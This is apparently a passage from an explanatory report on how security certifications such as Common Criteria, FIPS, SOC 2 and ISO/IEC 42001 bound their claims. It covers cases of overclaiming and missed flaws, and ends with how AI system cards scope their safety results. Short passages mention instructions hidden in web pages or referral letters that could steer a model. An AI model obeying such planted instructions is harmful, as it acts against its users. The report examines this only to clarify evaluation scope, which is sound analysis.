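Two sets of requirements follow, both in standardised language. Functional requirements state what the product does. In one Common Criteria example, a product must generate RSA encryption keys of at least 2,048 bits according to a named US standard. Assurance requirements state what evidence the vendor must supply and how closely the laboratory must examine it. A summary explains how the product meets each functional requirement. The conformance claims identify the edition of Common Criteria and any shared sets of requirements that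 the vendor has adopted.

### Checks against misleading descriptions

A TOE can be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. Common Criteria states that an evaluation of a part "should not be misrepresented as the evaluation of the entire IT product", where "should" marks a recommendation. The rules for the security target are stricter. The TOE reference must not hide that the evaluation left out major parts or security functions, and the product type must not mislead consumers.

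The methodology turns these rules into tasks for the laboratory. The evaluator checks that the TOE reference identifies one product and version and is not misleading. A vendor may use a well-known product name in the reference, but must make clear which part of that product the laboratory evaluated. The vendor may also name other companies' hardware or software that the TOE needs to run, as long as readers can see that the laboratory did not evaluate it.

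A vendor may also describe unevaluated features in the overview, since buyers might want to know about them, but must clearly separate them from the evaluated ones. Outside the introduction, the vendor must label an unevaluated security feature as unevaluated wherever it appears. If one label is missing, the evaluator must give this check a fail verdict. AI system cards have no comparable rule, so the summary of Astra's card could describe misalignment monitoring without mentioning the endpoint that lacks it.

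Evaluators check a product's type separately because buyers expect certain things of a firewall or an operating system. Common Criteria gives examples of products whose type would mislead buyers: a cash-machine card that cannot identify its user, a firewall that is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign, and a PC operating system that is secure only on a machine with no network connection and no disk drives. If a product lacks something its type implies, the evaluator must confirm that the overview adequately discusses the gap.

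The Common Criteria methodology calls for the physical scope to list each separately delivered part with its unique identifier, format and delivery method. A downloaded program and a couriered device would therefore have separate entries. The evaluator also compares the reference, overview and description, so a vendor cannot claim to cover the whole product in the summary and narrow the claim later.

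The laboratory uses the security target as its evidence for all these checks and does not review the vendor's advertisements as part of them. A vendor could therefore publish an accurate security target and still use the certificate to advertise the whole product.

### The evaluated configuration

A product with many options can meet its requirements with some settings and fail with others. Common Criteria deals with this through the guidance documents, which are part of the TOE. An operating system's ordinary manual may describe dozens of ways to set it up, but the guidance for the TOE may allow only one, or a group of configurations "that do not differ in security-relevant ways". The vendor has to identify these evaluated configurations in the security target.

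Every configuration the guidance allows must meet the requirements, so the vendor has a reason to allow few. Each exclusion narrows what the certificate covers, and someone who buys the product for an excluded feature gets little from the certificate. The condition that the configurations not differ in ways that affect security is a kind of transfer argument, and the evaluation is the place to challenge it.

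The guidance also has to help customers reach the evaluated configuration. Its preparative procedures cover accepting the delivered product, installing it securely and preparing the environment it will run in. Its operational guidance covers using the product after that. Both are compulsory at every assurance level. A customer who skips the preparative steps may run the certified version in a configuration that no laboratory examined.

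### What an assurance level measures

Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines each level as a package of assurance requirements. The levels differ in the design evidence that the vendor supplies, the amount of testing, and the attack potential, a rating of how capable an attacker the product must withstand. At EAL1, the laboratory tests the product against its stated functions and surveys known vulnerabilities. The higher levels add the following:

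| Level | What it adds | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | A basic design, the vendor's own test results, and a laboratory check on a sample of them | Basic |
| EAL3 | More complete test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | More design detail and the source code or hardware design for all the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured architecture | Moderate |
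| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies and a layered, simple design | High |
| EAL7 | Formal design descriptions and a laboratory check on all the vendor's test results | High |

The level shows how rigorously the laboratory examined the product. At every level, the laboratory analyses the functional requirements "in that ST", meaning the particular security target. Suppose one vendor claims only that its product keeps accurate audit records and has it certified at EAL4, while another claims audit records, encrypted storage and secure logins and has its product certified at EAL2. The laboratory examined the first product more closely, but for a much smaller claim, so nobody could tell from the levels alone which product is more secure.

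The level does have some bearing on security, because the attacker in the table gets stronger at higher levels. A product at EAL5 has withstood more capable testers than one at EAL2. But the testers were trying to defeat the functions in the security target under the assumptions stated there, so strong results are not evidence about a remote interface that the vendor left out of it.

The highest level, EAL7, tends to come with a narrow scope. It is currently practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality", because formally analyzing anything larger is too difficult. The lowest level, EAL1, does not require the vendor to define the security problem, so an EAL1 security target may not list any threats.

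Vendors can also add single requirements to a level. OpenText's login product is listed as "EAL3 augmented with ALC_FLR.3". ALC_FLR.3 stands for procedures to fix flaws found after release. None of the seven levels includes those procedures, so a buyer who cares about security updates will learn more from the suffix than from the level.

### Protection profiles and exact conformance

A vendor that writes its own security target can make it easier to meet by leaving out the functions most likely to fail, or by assuming the product won't face the attackers who could defeat it. Protection profiles limit this freedom. Each is a template for one type of product, such as a database or a network device, that sets out the threats, assumptions and requirements in advance. Customers, vendors, laboratories and academics can all help write one.

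A vendor that claims a profile has to meet all of its mandatory parts, since Common Criteria does not allow partial conformance. The profile's writers decide how closely vendors must follow it:

- Demonstrable conformance lets the vendor solve the same security problem in a different way, provided the vendor shows that the result is at least as demanding on the product.
- Strict conformance requires everything in the profile, and the vendor may add more.
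- Exact conformance requires everything in the profile and forbids extra security requirements. The vendor still chooses among any options that the profile offers.

Strict conformance already stops a vendor from dropping a difficult requirement. It also stops the vendor from adding convenient assumptions, because the vendor may rely on the product's surroundings to do "at most the same" as in the profile. If the profile expects a firewall to face hostile users, the vendor cannot assume friendly ones.

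Exact conformance bans extra claims, even of more security, to keep a certificate within limits the profile's writers have thought about. A profile can come with evaluation activities, which are specific instructions for testing each requirement. An extra requirement would have no such instructions, and it could interact with the others in ways the writers never considered. For the same reason, a vendor can combine two exact profiles only if each profile lists the other as one it can be combined with.

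A product may still have features that the profile doesn't mention. Exact conformance keeps them out of the security claims, which makes certificates for different products easier to compare but leaves those features without assurance. A vendor with an unusual and valuable protection may be unable to have it certified under that profile.

Two entries in Combitech's list for 2026 show why the protection profile matters. Both cover the same Kyocera printers, the TASKalfa MZ10500ci and MZ9500ci, with the same sponsor, the same edition of Common Criteria and the same level, EAL2 augmented with ALC_FLR.2. One entry gives the protection profile as "None", while the other names IEEE 2600.2, a profile for printers and similar office machines. A salesperson could truthfully describe either one as "Common Criteria, EAL2". Where IEEE 2600.2 applies, it sets a minimum for the claims. Where there is no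 profile, Kyocera was free to choose the claims, and a buyer has to read the security target to find out what they are.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page recommends that system architects match their needs to existing profiles, which cover the known threats to a class of technology. It also describes certification as only one part of a risk assessment, alongside factors such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

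### What happens when the product changes

A certificate applies to one version of a product, and most vendors have changed theirs by the time buyers install it. Certifying the product from scratch after each patch would be wasteful, so *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, describes how to extend a certificate to an updated version. Under the shared rules, which come from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), the first step is to judge how much the change matters.

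Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the vendor studies the change, tests it and writes an impact analysis report. The certification body uses the report to decide whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the body adds the new version to the original certificate's entry and publishes a maintenance report. If it is major, a laboratory must evaluate the changed product, reusing any old results that still apply, and the product gets a new certificate if it passes.

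Whether a change is minor or major depends on its effect on the evidence behind the certificate. A few changed lines may undo that evidence, even though a change throughout the product may not affect it. Renaming the product is normally minor, and so is new hardware outside the boundary if the connection to it stays the same. Changing the functional requirements is major because it changes the claim. A bug fix can be either, and the board gives no fixed method for deciding.

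Under version 3.1 of the rules, translated into Japanese as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), a series of minor changes counts as a major one if their combined effect on security is large enough. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* page, from Japan's certification body, tells vendors to compare each new version with the one originally certified as well as with the last one. Otherwise, a product could become very different from the tested version through changes that each looked harmless.

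CertAgent, software from Information Security Corporation for issuing digital certificates, shows how specific the records are. A maintenance record on the Common Criteria portal covers an update to version 8.0 of CertAgent/Dhuma, from patch level 0.3 to patch level 0.4:

| Item | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Version 8.0, patch level 0.3 | Version 8.0, patch level 0.4 |
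| Security target | Version 5.0.13, 9 September 2024 | Version 5.0.14, 4 January 2025 |
| Guidance | Version 3.0.5, 9 September 2024 | Version 3.0.7, 3 January 2025 |

The company's impact analysis report is dated 7 March 2025. The record identifies the covered product down to the patch level, so "CertAgent 8.0" alone would be too vague. Anyone installing patch level 0.4 also needs version 3.0.7 of the guidance, because the older instructions might not produce the evaluated configuration. A later patch would need its own entry before the certificate applied to it.

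Maintenance assesses whether the vendor's changes have weakened the product, but does not cover attacks discovered since the original certificate was issued. A product can therefore pass maintenance several times while becoming easier to break into. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* adds that approved maintenance does not change the certificate's expiry date.

New attacks call for a re-assessment, in which the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. In Japan, a product that still withstands attack at its original level gets a further five years by default, provided that the applicant has agreed to publish the report. If the product falls short and the report is public, the certificate keeps its original expiry date, but the level the product reached must also be made public. If it falls short and the report is private, the certificate goes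 into the archive. The applicant must choose between a public and a private report when applying and cannot switch from private to public later, so it can't wait for a good result before agreeing to publish.

### Criticisms and the scheme's replies

People often complain about the cost of certification, and certification bodies partly agree. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) describes re-evaluation as detailed and costly, and offers maintenance as a cheaper alternative. Laboratories can also reuse earlier work, for example by skipping analysis already done for a certified protection profile.

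The levels are meant to keep the cost of evaluation proportionate. Common Criteria does not expect EAL2 to take substantially more money or time than good commercial practice, and it describes EAL4 as probably the highest level that a vendor can afford to apply to an existing product line. EAL6 and EAL7 are for cases where the value at risk justifies the additional cost. These are expectations, not measurements of what vendors pay, but they suggest that close scrutiny will remain unusual for ordinary software.

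Delay is harder to answer, because products change faster than laboratories can examine them. Maintenance helps, but even for CertAgent's small update, the new security target and the impact report were dated about two months apart. Maintenance also depends heavily on the vendor, which tests its own change and argues that it is minor. CCDB assumes that certification bodies have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer". That trust seems reasonable when the vendor corrects a typing error in a manual, but a buyer would want the laboratory to re-examine the product after a rewrite of its login function. A service that its provider updates every week would strain the process further.

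Common Criteria involves a lot of paperwork. Part 1 of the 2022 edition runs to 167 pages and the evaluation methodology to 471. CCRA's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) lists errors and inconsistencies in those documents, with corrections, and applying its latest version is mandatory. In a March 2026 letter, the Common Criteria Users Forum, which has more than 895 participants, complained that the errata document had reached 263 pages and made the 2022 edition difficult to apply, and asked for revised standards as soon as possible (CCUF, 2026). ISO published new editions of at least two parts that spring, including ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which lists corrections of mistakes among its main changes.

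A deeper complaint is that laboratories examine documents when they should examine products. The rules on changes give this some support. If a laboratory has certified a product at EAL1, the vendor can change the source code and CCDB would regard the change as minor, because the source code was never part of the evidence. The vendor is expected to test the new code, but no independent evaluator has to. The complaint is weaker at higher levels, where the laboratory studies the code and attacks the product. At any level, someone who takes "certified" to mean that experts have checked the code may be wrong.

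The most serious criticism for anyone who wants to copy the method is that a vendor can define a small target of evaluation, assume a friendly environment, pass honestly and receive a valid certificate that is of little use to customers. The standard is deliberately flexible, and ISO/IEC warns in its introduction that irrelevant security properties, unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can make the results meaningless. It advises certification bodies to check for these problems and buyers to consider whether the evaluated properties suit their own situation.

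Protection profiles are a stronger reply than advice because they take the choice of claims away from the vendor, but they work only where a suitable profile exists and someone insists on it. Vendors can evidently still do without one, since OpenText's login product and one of the two Kyocera entries claim no profile. Customers of such products have to compare the security target with their own needs line by line. Many buyers wanted an independent evaluation because they lack the expertise to do that.

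## When have security certifications been claimed for more than they covered?

Buyers often see a security certificate advertised long before they see the document that limits its scope, and the advertisement sometimes claims more than the evaluators examined. People tend to group these cases with two other kinds of failure, in which the evaluators missed something or hardly anyone checked.

| Kind of case | What went wrong | Examples |
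|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | The certificate is genuine, but someone advertised it for more than the evaluators examined | Windows NT 3.5, Windows 2000, encrypted USB drives |
| Missed flaw | The certificate is genuine and covers the faulty part, but the evaluators did not find the fault | ROCA and EUCLEAK, both in Infineon's security chips |
| Missing checks | The certificate or seal implies checks that nobody carried out | TRUSTe's privacy seals, and the allegations against Delve |

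A vendor can fix an overclaim by rewording the advertisement or having more of the product evaluated. A missed flaw calls for better testing, and more careful wording would have done little to prevent it. If the checks never happened, someone has to supervise the certifier.

### Windows NT 3.5 and the missing network

Before Common Criteria, the US government rated operating systems against criteria known as the Orange Book. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran the evaluations. C2, one of the lower ratings, required a system to identify each user, control who could open which files, and log security-related events.

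The NSA gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating in July 1995. In Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998), Microsoft officials confirmed that the evaluators had tested it as a standalone system and had not looked at networking. The NSA's list of evaluated products included NT 3.5 on only three computers, two Compaq ProLiants and a Digital workstation. In Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the head of Microsoft's certification team said the ProLiants also had their floppy drives disabled.

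The floppy drives mattered because anyone who started a PC from a floppy disk could read its hard drive without running Windows, so none of the rated controls operated. A consultant demonstrated this at a conference in Washington that spring. I-NET, a company that reviewed NT for the Defense Information Systems Agency, concluded in June that the weakness made NT "incapable of providing the required C2 security features".

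The agency still planned to install NT on every system connected to its 6,500-node network. Its chief information officer, who did not know of I-NET's conclusions, told Route Fifty, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters." The NSA held that a system could earn C2 only if its software and hardware prevented unauthorised booting from a floppy disk. The rating was therefore sound for the machines the NSA had tested, but the official treated it as sufficient for a large network.

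Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* promotes NT Server as a network operating system, while explaining that the NSA had finished evaluating it only as a standalone "node" and was still working on the networking functions. It compares NT Server with a rival from Novell, which needed an add-on card to meet C2, and argues that other vendors could not claim "such a comprehensively secure environment" across desktop, server and network. It also describes NT's C2 implementation as "entirely software-based", although the tested ProLiants had relied on disabled drives.

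Resellers claimed more for NT Server than Microsoft did. Graves (1996), a critic of the company, conceded in *Microsoft continues to mislead public about Windows security* that Microsoft did not claim C2 security for NT Server when used as a server, "only many authorized distributors do". A developer that words its own claim carefully can still benefit when the companies selling its product leave out the conditions.

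The dispute became public in 1998. Ed Curry, whose company had worked with Microsoft on the C2 evaluation, wrote to the US defence secretary that Microsoft had misled the government into buying Windows NT 3.51 and 4.0, which the NSA had not rated. Microsoft emphatically denied this. Route Fifty's *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers* (1998) describes the web page that was central to the dispute. In answer to a question about whether Windows NT was secure enough for business use, Microsoft mentioned recent improvements to NT Server 4.0 and then wrote that Windows NT Server "has been certified at the C2 level by the U.S. government".

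A Microsoft spokesman said that the sentence referred to NT 3.5 with Service Pack 3 and admitted that it was badly worded. Microsoft then removed the statement. Curry insisted that the ambiguity was deliberate. Curry had fallen out with Microsoft over the contract, and the company that held it had since closed, which is a reason for caution about that claim. But nobody disputed what the page said, and a reader who did not already know which version the NSA had rated would probably have got the version wrong.

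Some buyers knew the limits of a certification and went ahead anyway. Nextgov's *DOD ignores security policy* (1998) reported that the Navy was deploying NT 4.0 on ships and on shore because the rated version could not be connected to a network. Captain Dan Galik, who managed the Navy's information security programme, argued that 4.0 had the same C2 features as 3.5 and that the NSA had not evaluated them yet. This is a weak transfer argument, because the code behind a feature can change between versions and the network exposes it to attacks that the first evaluation did not cover. Galik's better point was that the Navy also used firewalls and intrusion detection, so it was not relying on the operating system alone.

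Slow evaluation made the mismatch hard to avoid. A manager at Sun Microsystems told Nextgov that Sun had stopped submitting products to the NSA because each version was obsolete by the time it was rated. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* dates NT 4.0's own C2 rating, this time with networking, to December 1999, more than four years after the rating for 3.5.

### Windows 2000 and the friendly network

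Microsoft's next certificate did cover networking. Windows 2000 received it in October 2002 under the Common Criteria, at EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* identifies the certified product as the Professional, Server and Advanced Server editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix.

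In its much broader press release, Microsoft (2002) announced a certificate for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios" that any operating system had yet achieved, including virtual private networks and single sign-on. Microsoft gave the assurance level but left out the service pack, the hotfix and the protection profile (the template that set the security requirements). In an interview with two executives released the same day, Microsoft (2002) called the award "the highest level Common Criteria Certification" for such a broad set of scenarios. A hurried reader could easily have taken that to mean the highest level on the Common Criteria scale.

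The profile was the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protects against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It excludes situations that require protection against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers.

The certificate also came with assumptions about the network. According to Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, any other system that Windows 2000 communicates with is "assumed to be under the same management control" and subject to the same security policy. Few systems on the public internet meet that condition. A company that installed the certified version and chose every recommended setting could still leave the evaluated configuration by connecting the server to the internet. The Register (2002) quoted these assumptions two days after the announcement.

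The best-known critique is by Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* argues that an assurance level means nothing until the buyer knows the requirements. Someone who needs a program that paints the screen black gains nothing from one that paints it red, even if a laboratory has certified at EAL4 that it does so very reliably. Shapiro then translates CAPP's assumptions into advice to users not to connect the system to the internet, not to run email, and not to install software unless they completely trust its developer.

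Finally, Shapiro compares EAL4 to an audit that checks whether all the paperwork is present but never whether the numbers are right. Shapiro concludes from these points that a government certificate had confirmed that Windows security was hopelessly inadequate.

The argument about assumptions is the strongest because it is based on the profile's own wording. One reader objected that CAPP is also, in its own words, suitable for "a moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied that "moderate" was an unfortunate word and a sign of grade inflation, since people in the field feared that buyers would see real assurance as impossibly difficult. That explanation is a guess about motives, but the profile explicitly excludes determined attackers, which is more informative to a buyer than the word "moderate".

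Shapiro overstates the case against EAL4. Even in 2002, the vendor had to give the laboratory part of the source code, yet Shapiro claims that an evaluation at this level does not have to examine the software at all. The conclusion also goes too far, because evaluators who did not test Windows 2000 against determined attackers had no evidence that it would either resist them or fail. Shapiro was also building a research operating system, EROS, and expected it to earn the top level. Shapiro is fair to Microsoft in one respect, acknowledging that CAPP was the most complete operating-system profile available and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better served.

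In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) accepted the general idea of Shapiro's essay but complained that people kept citing it as a refutation of Common Criteria as a whole. In Jarvis's view, critics and enthusiasts alike overstated what an assurance level shows about a product's security. Jarvis also noted that protection profiles had not been adopted as widely as their supporters had hoped.

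Whether Microsoft overclaimed is less clear than in the NT case. It named the right product and level, and published guides that set out the assumptions and settings. But the phrase "real-world scenarios" suggests real-world attackers, and the evaluation had assumed that most such attackers would be absent. Microsoft cautioned that the recommended settings were "specifically targeted at achieving Common Criteria certification" and that customers should test them thoroughly before using them, but few readers of the press release would have guessed that the certified settings might not suit their own networks.

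A buyer who read the word "independent" in the release might also have wanted to know that the evaluator had worked for Microsoft. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) ran the laboratory that evaluated Windows 2000, and the *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) lists SAIC as its author, working for Microsoft. A US government body oversaw the evaluation, and Shapiro's critique did not allege that the arrangement affected the result.

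Vendors commonly quoted the level without the requirements. GovLoop, a website for people who work in government, observed years later that product literature was full of EAL numbers but rarely mentioned the properties that the laboratory had tested, and called a level with no profile "effectively meaningless". The article offers a partial excuse for leaving out the exact configuration. An EAL4 evaluation typically took 12 to 18 months, by which time the tested hardware might no longer be on sale. The vendor and the customer's security officer then had to agree whether the differences between the tested and current hardware mattered. This doesn't excuse leaving out the profile, which can be named in a few letters.

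### The USB drives with an unchecked lock

For some encrypted USB drives, the gap between what was certified and what was used was inside the package the customer bought, rather than in the customer's surroundings as with Windows 2000. FIPS 140-2 was a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and decrypt data, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the certificates. NIST's *Certificate #932* covers the "S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller", hardware inside SanDisk's drives, with the condition "When operated in FIPS mode".

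Slashdot's *Encryption Cracked On NIST-Certified Flash Drives* describes how vendors promoted entire flash drives as suitable for sensitive but unclassified government data and emphasised the NIST certificate.

The owner opened a drive by typing a password into a Windows program, which checked it and then sent the drive a command to unlock. The German security firm SySS examined that program in 2009. *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) reports SySS's finding that, after a successful login, the program sent the same string of characters to every drive of that type, whatever the password was. Anyone holding a drive could therefore send the string and read the files without the password, and SySS wrote a tool that did so. The 256-bit AES encryption itself remained unbroken. *PRION:CVE 2010 0221*, Vulners' vulnerability record for Kingston's drives, identifies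 the underlying mistake as checking the password on the computer instead of in the drive's own hardware.

According to Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), the affected drives included SanDisk and Verbatim models with "FIPS Edition" in their names, as well as uncertified models from those two companies and Kingston. All three companies released software updates. NIST said that the fault appeared to be in "the software authorizing decryption" and not in the module it had certified, but that it was considering whether to change its certification process.

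NIST was right about the boundary, but its reply would have been little comfort to someone who had lost a drive full of personnel records. A customer could not use the drive without the password program, and a thief would naturally try the password first. The evaluators had examined the drive's strong encryption, but nobody had examined the password program that the vendors sold with it. An AI developer would make the same mistake by testing a filter thoroughly and ignoring the software that decides which requests reach it.

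Calling such a product a "certified drive" hides the difference between a drive and the module inside it. Kingston's case is a confusing example. Route Fifty listed the company's affected drives as uncertified, but NIST's *Certificate #929* covers a Kingston module and describes it as the core component of a secure USB drive. A vendor could have avoided the problem by accurately stating that "NIST has validated the encryption chip but not the password software", though this would probably have hurt sales.

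### Flaws that certified evaluations missed

A certified product can also be insecure when its certificate is advertised accurately. Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplies security chips for identity cards, login tokens and computers. In 2017, researchers published ROCA, an attack on RSA keys generated by one of Infineon's software libraries. *ROCA*, a web page by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research group that found the flaw, reports that the flaw had been present in certified devices since at least 2012, including some certified at EAL5+ (EAL5 with additional requirements).

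An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone can see their product, but working back from the product to the primes should take far too long to be practical. Infineon's library saved time by choosing only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a known product of small primes, and k and a are secret whole numbers. An attacker can guess a and then use a method published by Don Coppersmith in 1996 to find k, if the guess is right. Ansper (2017), in a presentation on Estonia's identity cards, gives the figures for a 2,048-bit key. With the best choice of parameters, there are about 2^34 possible values of a, or roughly 17 billion, and each takes about a fifth of a second to test.

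The attack takes about 140 years of work on a single processor core, so anyone who can rent a few thousand cores can carry it out. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, estimated that the electricity would cost about $1,000 per key. The attacker needs only the public key, which its owner normally shares freely.

Estonians used their cards to sign documents and access government and private services. The authorities blocked the affected cards' certificates on 3 November 2017 and issued new ones, and officials reported no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

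The chip's certification covered key generation, so the ROCA case was not an overclaim. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) notes that the certificate covered the chip together with its firmware, and describes the flaw as subtle, unlike the usual case of a company inventing its own amateur encryption. A statement of the certificate's scope would not have warned the Estonian government about the flaw. Under the heading "Certified is not Secure", Ansper concluded that certification does not establish that a product is safe against every known and unknown threat. Advertising even an ordinary certificate as proof of such safety would be an overclaim.

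In 2024, the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on another Infineon library, which produced digital signatures using ECDSA rather than RSA. One step in the calculation, a modular inversion, took slightly more or less time depending on secret values. An attacker with the device in hand could measure its electromagnetic emissions, work out the secret key and clone the device. NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small token people use to log in to accounts. The paper, *EUCLEAK*, cites Infineon's statement that the chip family can reach certification levels up to EAL6+.

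The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. Those evaluations are much weaker evidence than 80 independent ones would be if the laboratories looked in the same places or reused earlier results, which Common Criteria allows. Likewise, passing 80 tests is weaker evidence of an AI model's safety if the tests were built from similar prompts.

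Germany's federal security office had to recertify some affected products, which met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. In late 2024, the security company NCC Group worked on duplicating the attack at a client's request, according to Kondziela (2025) in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

The difference between a missed flaw and an overclaim also applies to AI. Suppose a developer reports that its model, when used in its consumer app, resists instructions hidden in web pages. If an attacker later finds a hidden instruction that works in that app, the tests missed a flaw. If the attack works only on an API endpoint without the app's filters, the report is still correct, but anyone who advertised it as covering the endpoint has overclaimed.

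### Seals and reports without the checks

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to show they met its standards for handling personal data. It told the public that it rechecked every company with a seal each year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

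The problem with TRUSTe's seal was mostly that reviews could be out of date. A site might have passed its first review and then displayed the seal for years without another. Visitors could not tell a current seal from an outdated one. Reading the scope more carefully would not have helped them, because the seal's stated terms included the yearly check that TRUSTe had allegedly not done.

A more serious accusation surfaced in March 2026 against Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing security audits. Its customers wanted SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls, and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. In *Delve*, DeepDelver accused the company of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. Auditors then allegedly signed off on reports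 that Delve itself had in effect written.

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver is a group of anonymous former customers who worked from a leaked spreadsheet. They alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Auditors use templates and many start-ups run on the same cloud services, which could explain similar wording, but identical descriptions of tests and results at hundreds of companies would be much harder to explain.

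IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve has denied the allegations and says it does not issue compliance reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, said it had asked the company to leave its programme. The request shows a loss of trust in Delve but does not establish that the reports were false.

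If the allegations are true, many of Delve's customers may have unknowingly made false statements to their own clients. IANS warns that companies that relied on the flawed reports could be liable. An honest company can therefore repeat an unsupported claim, much as an NT distributor could repeat a rating without its conditions, although the distributor could at least have looked up what the NSA had tested.

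### What AI companies' certificates cover

AI companies now display SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, often on the same web pages that describe their safety work. Even when the auditors do their work properly, these documents cover much less than a reader might assume from the phrase "certified AI".

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks and likely effects of its AI systems, decide how to handle them, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that these processes exist and that people follow them. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate, which covers how the company manages its AI and not Claude itself.

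The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers and no minimum resistance to attack. Two companies could both hold valid certificates even if one's model refused nearly every request for help with a weapon and the other's refused half. The second company would have to show that it had assessed the risk and followed its own process for dealing with it. A good process should lead to safer models over time, and a buyer can reasonably count the certificate in a company's favour, but the certificate cannot replace a test of the model.

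SOC 2 is further from model behaviour. The auditor examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The auditor typically checks who can reach customer data, how quickly staff lose access when they leave, and whether someone reviews changes to the software. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

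A clean SOC 2 report might give a hospital good reason to believe that an AI provider restricts access to patient records. It would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice about doses or follows an instruction hidden in a referral letter. The SOC 2 category called "processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and as authorised, under controls that the company itself describes. An auditor can confirm that a service delivered every answer the model produced without judging whether the answers were safe.

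An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a scope statement that names the activities or products it covers, and a company can leave out a new product or a recently acquired business. A SOC 2 report describes the system the auditor examined and usually lists controls that customers must operate themselves, much like the assumptions in a security target. Companies tend to share the full SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement, so most visitors to a company's website see a badge but not the description of the system.

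According to Corporate Compliance Insights, procurement teams demand one of these reports, the vendor hands it over, and "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". A buyer should check that the report names the product on offer and covers a recent period, then ask separately for safety tests of the model on the deployment path the buyer will use.

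## How do model cards and system cards bound their claims today?

Buyers who want safety tests of a model, not just a certificate for its developer, will usually find them in a model card or system card. The developer writes the card and decides how precisely to describe the settings behind each result. In its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses many limits, usually in a sentence next to the relevant result. But the summary at the front of the Astra card omits some of them, and OpenAI's other documents sometimes describe a safeguard differently from the card.

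### Results for one setting, used for another

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that runs extra computation in parallel as it answers. OpenAI generally treats the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risks or the safeguards needed.

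Applying GPT-5.5's results to Pro is reasonable given that the two have identical weights, which is a fairly good reason to expect similar behavior. The evidence is thinner, since the main table of scores on difficult harmful requests covers GPT-5.5 and three older models but not Pro. OpenAI did run both products on several tests of ability, and Pro was somewhat stronger. Pro scored 39.3% on biochemistry questions, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.5. On a test of the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, Pro scored 81.67%, above the experts' 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below the experts.

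These gaps show that the setting changes what the model can do, but not that the proxy fails, since a more capable model may be just as willing to refuse. Running a few hundred harmful requests through both products would show whether the setting changes refusals too.

OpenAI is more precise about another figure, its estimate that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate the company's harassment policy. To get it, OpenAI took real users' conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. The estimate ignores every safeguard except the model's own training, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower. OpenAI also calls the method experimental because it did not quite reproduce the rates in GPT-5.4 Thinking's own traffic. Reporting the estimate as "one ChatGPT reply in 1,800 is harassment" would describe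 ChatGPT without most of its safeguards.

A low score can also come from a fault in the test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text; its policies allow such translations. It left the score in the table and added a note.

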